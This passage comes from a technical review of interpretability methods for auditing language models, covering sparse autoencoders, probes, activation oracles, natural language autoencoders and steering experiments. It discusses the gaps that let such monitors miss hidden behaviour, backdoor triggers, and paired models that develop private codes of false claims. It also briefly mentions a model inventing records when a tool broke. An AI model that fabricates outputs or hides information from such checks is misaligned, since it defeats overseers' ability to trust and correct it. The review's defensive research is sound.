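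Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Feature frequencies in this test ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour usually cares about the rare ones. Interference is worse in this test than in most real cases. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, it gives a typical reading an error of about √(20/100) = 0.45, compared with 0.125 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. The percentages may therefore be too pessimistic for language models, but the gap between variance explained and features found is a reason to be cautious about any dictionary.

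When researchers switch latents on and off, they often add the reconstruction error back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model otherwise behaves normally. The model can then still use whatever the dictionary missed. If switching off every relevant latent leaves a behaviour unchanged, the cause of that behaviour may be in the error.

An ordinary dictionary is also applied to one token at one layer, while models move information between tokens and across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, attention had copied a word's first letter to the last token of the prompt by about layer 17, and changing the original token after that had little effect. In the weekday task, the copying happened between layers 15 and 17. An auditor who queries the word itself in a late layer might find a feature that no longer influences the answer. Crosscoders can follow a feature through several layers, but they don't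 follow it between tokens.

### Dictionaries compared with probes

A dictionary's latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. They could still make better detectors, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents might be less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data than one that can use every number in the activation.

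Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse, although the researchers had hoped these would do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

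In a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and others, 2025) tested probes on latents against logistic regression on the activations, using many datasets and several conditions chosen to make probing difficult. Logistic regression did better on average in every condition. Probes on latents did better on some individual datasets, so the team also tried adding them to a set of other methods and choosing among the results, but this gave no consistent gain over a set without them.

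The team had wanted the dictionaries to outperform the baselines, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how their promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had a strong enough baseline. This happened in ordinary detection and when they used latents to look for accidental correlations and badly labelled data. They also doubt that lower reconstruction error, which newer designs achieve, is a good guide to usefulness.

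For each of the 26 letters, Chanin and colleagues compared a probe that detects tokens starting with that letter to the best matching latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary. No dictionary matched the probes' average F1. In dictionaries that used few latents per token, the letter latents were precise but missed many tokens, while in those that used more, they missed fewer tokens but were less precise. Absorption accounts for some of the misses.

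The main defence of learned dictionaries is that they should not be used for detection. Peng and others state this argument in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

The weekday circle supports this defence. Engels and colleagues found it by grouping latents, without labelling any days. At layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day in the plane from the dictionary affected the answer somewhat less than changing it with a trained probe. But when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the dictionary's plane still worked, while the probe had no useful effect. So a flawed dictionary can help researchers find something real, and an auditor could use it to suggest a concept and then train a probe to detect that concept. The defence doesn't help an auditor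 establish that no worrying concept is present, because discovery also requires the dictionary to have an entry for the concept.

### Attempts to fix the dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and others introduced in 2025, nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so does each larger group that contains them. Suppose a dog's activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "animal" and one for "dog", and the inner dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog". The inner dictionary's squared error is 2 if the animal latent is inactive and 1 if it activates. Activating reduces the error by 1 and adds only λ to the sparsity penalty, so training should make the animal latent activate on dogs.

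This protects only concepts broad enough to enter the inner dictionary. "Deception" and its subtypes might all end up in the outer part, where training discourages absorption no more than before. Matryoshka was also among the three designs that recovered 7–9% of features in Korznikov and colleagues' test. It found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

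Several 2026 papers change the training in other ways. *C²R* attributes absorption to choosing latents separately for each example and adds a penalty that makes the choices more consistent across a batch. It reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts patterns of words occurring together in the training text, which reduced absorption in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. *Tree SAE* trains the dictionary to learn a hierarchy, so that a general latent for female names can coexist with a specific one for "Lily".

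These improvements are useful, but reducing absorption wouldn't necessarily make dictionaries more consistent. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduced agreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so the two problems probably have different causes.

### The four guarantees

A database has fixed records, stable names, complete answers and trustworthy negatives. Each problem undermines at least one of these:

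| Problem | Guarantee it removes | Effect on a query |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Stable names, complete answers | "Punctuation" in one dictionary becomes commas and full stops in another, and finding one misses the other |
| Composition and merging | Stable names | "Square" exists only as part of "blue square", or "apple" only as "fruit" |
| Absorption | Complete answers, trustworthy negatives | "Animal" returns no dogs |
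| Dependence on the seed | Fixed records | Retraining replaces more than half of the entries |
| Circles and curves | Fixed records | The value is a position among several latents, so no single record contains it |
| Unexplained variance and movement between tokens | Complete answers, trustworthy negatives | The feature is in the error or at another token |

If everyone who examines a model uses the same published dictionary, its entries and their numbers stay the same, so two auditors can check each other's work. But they would also share the dictionary's gaps. If both failed to find a concept, their agreement would not be evidence that the model lacked it.

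## Language models that describe activations in words

A language model that describes activations in ordinary words can mention anything it has words for, while a dictionary is limited to a fixed list of entries. The auditor doesn't need to label latents or search a catalogue, but now has the difficulty of deciding whether to believe the description.

The simplest approach needs no training. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and others introduced Patchscopes. A researcher copies an activation into the model while it processes a different prompt, then reads the output. Minder and colleagues used this method to interpret their activation differences. But models don't normally process activations inserted this way, and the output can be meaningless.

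In the same year, Pan and others trained a language model to do this better. They called the task of answering questions about a model's activations LatentQA. They instructed a model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a language model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant was using, with correct answers based on the instruction.

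### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with some small trained additions. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

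h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), scaling it to the same length gives (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9). This scaling lets one oracle accept activations from any layer, and even differences between two models' activations. It also removes the length of v, so an oracle given such a difference can't distinguish a large change from a small one.

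Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. The first were Pan's questions about instructions. The second were yes-or-no questions from seven labelled collections, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one H100 chip.

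The oracles also answered questions from seven collections they had not been trained on, where untrained copies did little better than guessing. But an oracle can answer such questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that were not in the text. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles had never received activations from these retrained models. On the open models, they answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 35%.

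The retrained models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly when asked directly, so an auditor would learn more by asking them than by using an oracle. An oracle is more useful when a model won't answer, and the oracles beat other white-box tools on models trained to keep secrets. Varied training data also helped, with the oracle trained on all three kinds of example doing best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

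### When the question supplies the answer

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often give an answer even when they have little information. The wording of the question can then strongly affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings moved test scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an explanation that the oracle can accept.

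These oracles were trained on one narrow set of questions, which probably made them less reliable than Karvonen's. But any oracle could guess a plausible answer from the question alone. An auditor can check for this by asking the same question about activations from ordinary conversations. If 30% of those answers also indicate that the model suspects a trick, a "yes" for the suspicious conversation is much weaker evidence.

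Predictive concept decoders, which a team including Choi and Steinhardt introduced in 2025, are designed to limit guessing. They pass the activation through a sparse set of learned concepts and answer only from the active ones, so an auditor can see which concepts an answer was based on. The drawback is a return to a fixed list of concepts, presumably with the gaps that such lists have.

### Natural language autoencoders

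A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the target model. It takes no question, so it suits inventory queries, while an oracle suits presence queries.

The activation verbalizer is a full copy of the target. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and includes one special token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace that token's stored vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its final activation into a reconstruction. Training the pair means minimising

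loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU used for sparse autoencoders.

Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer writes nonsense about a vector it has never received in that position. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text that broke off at random points and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance. Opus had read only the text, though, so the verbalizer first learned to write Opus's guesses about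 what the target's activations represented.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the openly released NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If the reconstruction error is 0.5 for one and 0.3 for another, training shifts the verbalizer towards the second. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild activations from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

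The loss does not require the descriptions to be informative, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they were, using five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they examined, but some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one task for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

A better argument for the method is that it revealed a problem researchers had not asked about, and it is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led them to it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated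 prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

Reading a whole transcript this way takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Training also takes substantial compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips to train an NLA.

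### False claims and hidden codes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. In this typical error, the description got the general topic right but invented the detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were true more often than statements about details, and that statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

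They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims were false. These tests all used claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model is planning.

Another worry is that the two models could develop a code, since the descriptions only have to be usable by the reconstructor, not readable by a human. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying much on particular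 words or on the order of the points.

### Editing a description

A researcher can test whether a description captures something the model uses by editing the description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

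The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was at least 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, because some lines came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

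The edited description in this test contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers is less open to this objection, because the edit changed the model's choice of number without naming a new one.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to treating a good reconstruction of an activation as evidence that its description is true. Their example is a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the reconstruction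 score unchanged. If the second claim does improve the reconstruction, the score rises because the reconstructed vector is closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

Critics of the reconstruction score don't accept the editing experiments as a defence of it. Those experiments show that a word such as "rabbit" picks out a state that influences the output, but the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its output, not from the score. A false description that picked out the same state would have scored just as high.

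This is correct about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, such as tracing which features produced an answer when a model ignored a rigged calculator. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where auditors most need them, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims. That seems too pessimistic, because an auditor could run Šekrst and Geld's own proposed test on a deployed model. They suggest editing each claim about what a state does and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim stays unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts. The result would be evidence about the state's effects,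 but it might not settle whether to call the state an aim.

The objection does not establish how often high-scoring descriptions are false in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) includes a relevant experiment by Zhang and Turner. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start, which used ordinary descriptions for one and implausible descriptions for the other. After reinforcement learning, the two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's. The judge may have been too strict, but the comparison between the two NLAs is good evidence that reconstruction does little to remove false claims.

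### Can the score recognise a false claim?

Denamganaï tested the score on individual descriptions, using a released NLA for the same Qwen model and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, which scored higher the closer its direction was to that of the real activation. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the description, for example turning "trademark" into "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

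The geometry explains why. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the average increase for each kind of change:

| Change to the description | Increase in error |
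|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims unchanged | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

So the score penalises a harmless rewording about 30 times as much as a false claim.

The 60.2% probably makes the NLA look somewhat worse than it is. Denamganaï had to assume that the claims in the NLA's original description were true, but many such claims are false. When the original claim is false, the test compares two false claims, so the success rate should be about 50%. If this were the case for half the altered claims, the success rate on the others would be about 70%. The study is also a draft by one author, covers one released NLA, and tested only claims about the conversation, which an auditor can check by reading it. It is still unknown how well the score does on claims about the model's plans.

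*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined claims one by one in another test of a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Reconstructions from the descriptions averaged 0.84 for similarity to the original activations, on a scale where 0 was chance and 1 was perfect. Dingeto then reversed each of 1,517 specific claims and counted a claim as grounded if reversing it lowered the score by more than a threshold. The share of grounded claims was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

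Dingeto calls the roughly 2% figure a lower bound because the test misses a lot. In a control, the test detected a topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation definitely encoded it. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. Denamganaï's angles also suggest that the thresholds were strict, since an extra 0.06 degrees on top of 22 lowers the similarity by about 0.0004, far below even 0.02. More tellingly, a probe recovered specific facts from the activation only about a third as well as it recovered the general topic. The verbalizer may therefore be inventing many of the details in a description because the activation doesn't contain them.

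### Codes made of false claims

Dingeto also trained NLAs on small models that read stories and market reports built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false statements carried information. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the object was a lamp. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

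Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed the codes. The reconstruction then depended on only 8–23% of the claims in the coded parts of the description, down from 53–89%. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

This seems to conflict with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found little sign of codes, and with Denamganaï, who found that rewording by an outside model worsened reconstruction by only 2.1% of the gap between the original description and one from another conversation. But a good paraphrase or French translation preserves every claim, including the false ones. If "mirror" stands for a lamp, "looking glass" may too. Those tests can therefore rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes made of false claims. A separately trained reconstructor is the better test, and work by Anurin, which Denamganaï cites,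 hints at what it might show in larger models. Anurin used one model's reconstructor on another model's descriptions, and the mismatch worsened reconstruction by as much as undoing 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss may reflect real differences between the models, so it isn't proof of a code.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's training, it adds small linear classifiers that have to read chosen content from the activations:

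loss = prediction loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much this matters. On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, fresh probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 with RECAP, compared with 0.77–0.80 without it. The prediction loss rose by 0.010, which is too little to distinguish from zero. A new verbalizer's statements about the words were true 44% of the time, up from 6%. When an adversary edited descriptions to include lies that barely affected the reconstruction score, the probes still separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.95, while probes on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

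Only a developer can use RECAP, since it has to be applied during training, and someone has to choose the content in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. An outside auditor with a finished model would have to rely on ordinary probes.

### Longer training and better recipes

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make the descriptions more useful. Their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B received one activation from layer 24. The improved version also received the activations from 27 other layers at the same token, plus a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at earlier tokens. The last 50 training steps used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones.

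The improved NLA did better on most of the researchers' tests, and the rewards for accuracy substantially raised the share of true claims. The researchers had to add these rewards late in training, because using them throughout a long run led to descriptions that avoided errors by being vague and full of hedges.

They also followed their test scores through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs. Every score improved during the first 100 steps, but two then fell while reconstruction was still improving. One measured whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without written working, and the other whether they revealed the period in which a book was written. This is perhaps the clearest practical evidence against using the reconstruction score as a measure of quality. An auditor choosing between versions of an NLA should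 test them on tasks similar to the planned audit.

To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing trained another version to describe the average activation over as many as 256 tokens. At that width, a 10,000-token transcript would need about 40 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging dilutes anything the model represents at only one or two tokens, but it can strengthen a signal that lasts for many tokens. When Qwen invented a record because a tool was broken, wider averages were more likely to produce descriptions such as "mock license records", until the window became longer than the invented passage.

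### What can be put into words?

A verbalizer can sometimes reveal information that is missing from the target model's own answers. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on identifying the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen didn't use when answering from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

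In other cases, an activation contains information that the verbalizer leaves out. In Dingeto's experiment with Pythia, a probe and a verbalizer looked for the chosen words in the same activations. When both found the same share of the words that were present, about 80% of the probe's detections were correct, compared with 44–63% of the verbalizer's statements. A larger reconstructor and direct rewards for truth did not close the gap.

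Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They don't know how common this is. Like a dictionary, an NLA can also miss information that reaches the output through other tokens or layers.

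Some questions may have no answer in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Whether the hint was the cause depends on what the model would have said without it. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the recipe helped. An auditor can instead remove the hint and run the model again.

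## Checking an answer by intervening and tracing

A probe, dictionary or verbalizer can correctly detect a feature that has no effect on the output. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's demographic group without using it. The feature might matter only for other prompts, or the model might already have copied the information to another token.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers across prompts. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much.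 The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Ablation, steering and patching

An auditor can test a feature's role by changing its strength and letting the rest of the model run. Let h be the activation, v the feature's direction (with length 1), and s = h · v its strength. If h is (4, 3) and v is (0.6, 0.8), s is 4.8, and the basic tests give:

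| Test | New activation | Example | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | h − sv | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |
| Ablation to the average strength, m = 2 | h + (m − s)v | (2.32, 0.76) | 2 |
| Steering by α = 2 | h + αv | (5.2, 4.6) | 6.8 |
| Patching from a run with strength t = 1 | h + (t − s)v | (1.72, −0.04) | 1 |

Ablation tests whether the output depended on the feature, and steering tests whether more of the feature can change it. Patching tests whether the feature accounts for a difference between two prompts. For a dictionary's latent, s is the latent's own activation, and the auditor should add the reconstruction error back after the change, as Jørgensen and Hansen do in *Steering LLMs?* (2026).

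Researchers can also patch a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

The usual control for steering is a random direction of equal length, since any large enough addition can disrupt a model. Without this control, Luikham would have overstated the specific effect of the fabrication direction. An unrelated feature's direction is a stricter control, because a random direction may hardly affect anything the model uses. For ablation, the auditor can remove other latents of similar strength and check that unrelated abilities remain. For patching, a useful control is to patch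 from a second prompt in which the feature has the same value, which should leave the answer unchanged.

Even with controls, a negative result can mislead. McGrath and others (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that later components can compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. Steering may also need more strength than the auditor tried. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), some selected latents had not reached the steering threshold even at the highest strength tested. Their share ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-weight model to 46% at layer 36.

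Steering results can also be poor evidence of what a latent represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of three supposed reasoning latents in Gemma 3 12B. Steering with one left accuracy on competition mathematics at 26.7%, and steering with the other two lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. Higher scores wouldn't have shown that the latents represented reasoning either, because simple changes to the wording can improve performance on such tests.

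### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Ablating a million latents one at a time would take too long, but an auditor can estimate the effects with the same kind of gradient that Kim and colleagues used for stripes. If F is the log-probability of the answer, then

change in F ≈ (new activation − old activation) · ∇F

In the table's first row, the activation changes by (−2.88, −3.84). With a gradient of (0.1, −0.05), the predicted change is −0.288 + 0.192 = −0.096. The auditor can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt and reuse it for every latent.

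Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of models and dictionaries. Among single-latent ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer's probability would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. Linear probes were right in only 17–35%. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents inactive there, which may explain why they did worse than guessing.

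More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix the probes. Suppose the second number in the activation is 0 for every prompt. A model that outputs the first number and a model that outputs the first plus five times the second would then behave identically on every prompt, but steering along the second number would change the output of only the model that uses it. Guo and colleagues prove this in general. The gradient avoids the problem because it comes from the model's weights, but it is accurate only for small enough changes, so it is best for choosing which latents to ablate. The auditor still needs to run those ablations.

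### Do latents steer better than simple baselines?

A latent that detects a concept may be bad at producing it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared detection and steering for 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, a language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0. The averages were:

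| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but not steering. The probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary's poor results are partly due to poor labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

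Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering on the choice of latents. One latent in their examples activates on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. To find latents like the "hair" one, Arad and colleagues strengthened each latent while the model processed "In my experience," and checked whether the tokens its direction should promote became likely. Few latents scored highly on both this test and a test of how well those tokens matched the text that activated the latent.

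They then removed latents with low output scores and ran AxBench again on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, since the unfiltered latents also did much better than in the original test. At layer 31, most of the gain appeared even without filtering. Filtering also removes some concepts from the average, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all 500.

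Filters did less well in a later test. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter based on both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. On Gemma 2 2B, it improved on the unfiltered score of 0.140 by 23.2% and on the score of Arad and colleagues' filter by 30.5%. If both percentages use the same measure, Arad and colleagues' filter did slightly worse than no filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched latents to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On Gemma 2 9B, latents for several forums steered about as well as the LoRA reference but worse than prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection procedure made little difference.

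This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the comparison with LoRA isn't fair. The LoRA scores came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used popular topics for which they had already found good latents. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, so these were probably easier. The researchers didn't manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure.

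Prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to write about baseball. An auditor wants to know whether a particular latent affects the output, which a prompt can't show. For auditing, the main lesson of the dispute is that a good label or detection score is weak evidence about what a latent does to the output.

### Patching through an unused path

An intervention can change the output in exactly the expected way and still mislead. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes three numbers from its input x and then an output y:

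h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third number carries the input to the output. The first also equals x but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch picked up the difference between the runs from the disconnected first number and moved it into the normally inactive second number. The new output makes the patch seem to have found where the network stores x, even though the third number hasn't changed.

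The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and others had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward component in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find directions that made the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from the output:

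| Patched activation | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

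A reduction of 100% would leave the model with no average preference. Most of the feed-forward direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction worked almost as well without that part. Feed-forward components contain many misleading directions that an optimiser could find. This one has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output.

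Editing facts in a model has a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact in those weights.

In a 2024 reply, a team including Geiger, who helped develop the optimisation method, argued that reasonable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network partly supports the first point. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), the activation's strength is 0.71x and the output weight is 1.41, so this direction contributes x to the output. The other two directions contribute x and −x, which cancel. So it is just as correct to say that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal.

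Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but respond that in a real model such a redescription would have to mix activations from different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. For an auditor, the more important problem is that the patch produced the activation (3, 2, 1), although the second number is always 0 in normal operation. The result shows what the network can do with an unusual activation, which may not be how it ordinarily works. An auditor can look for this problem by removing the disconnected part of a direction, patching the whole component, and checking whether the patched activations are in the normal range.

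### Transcoders and attribution graphs

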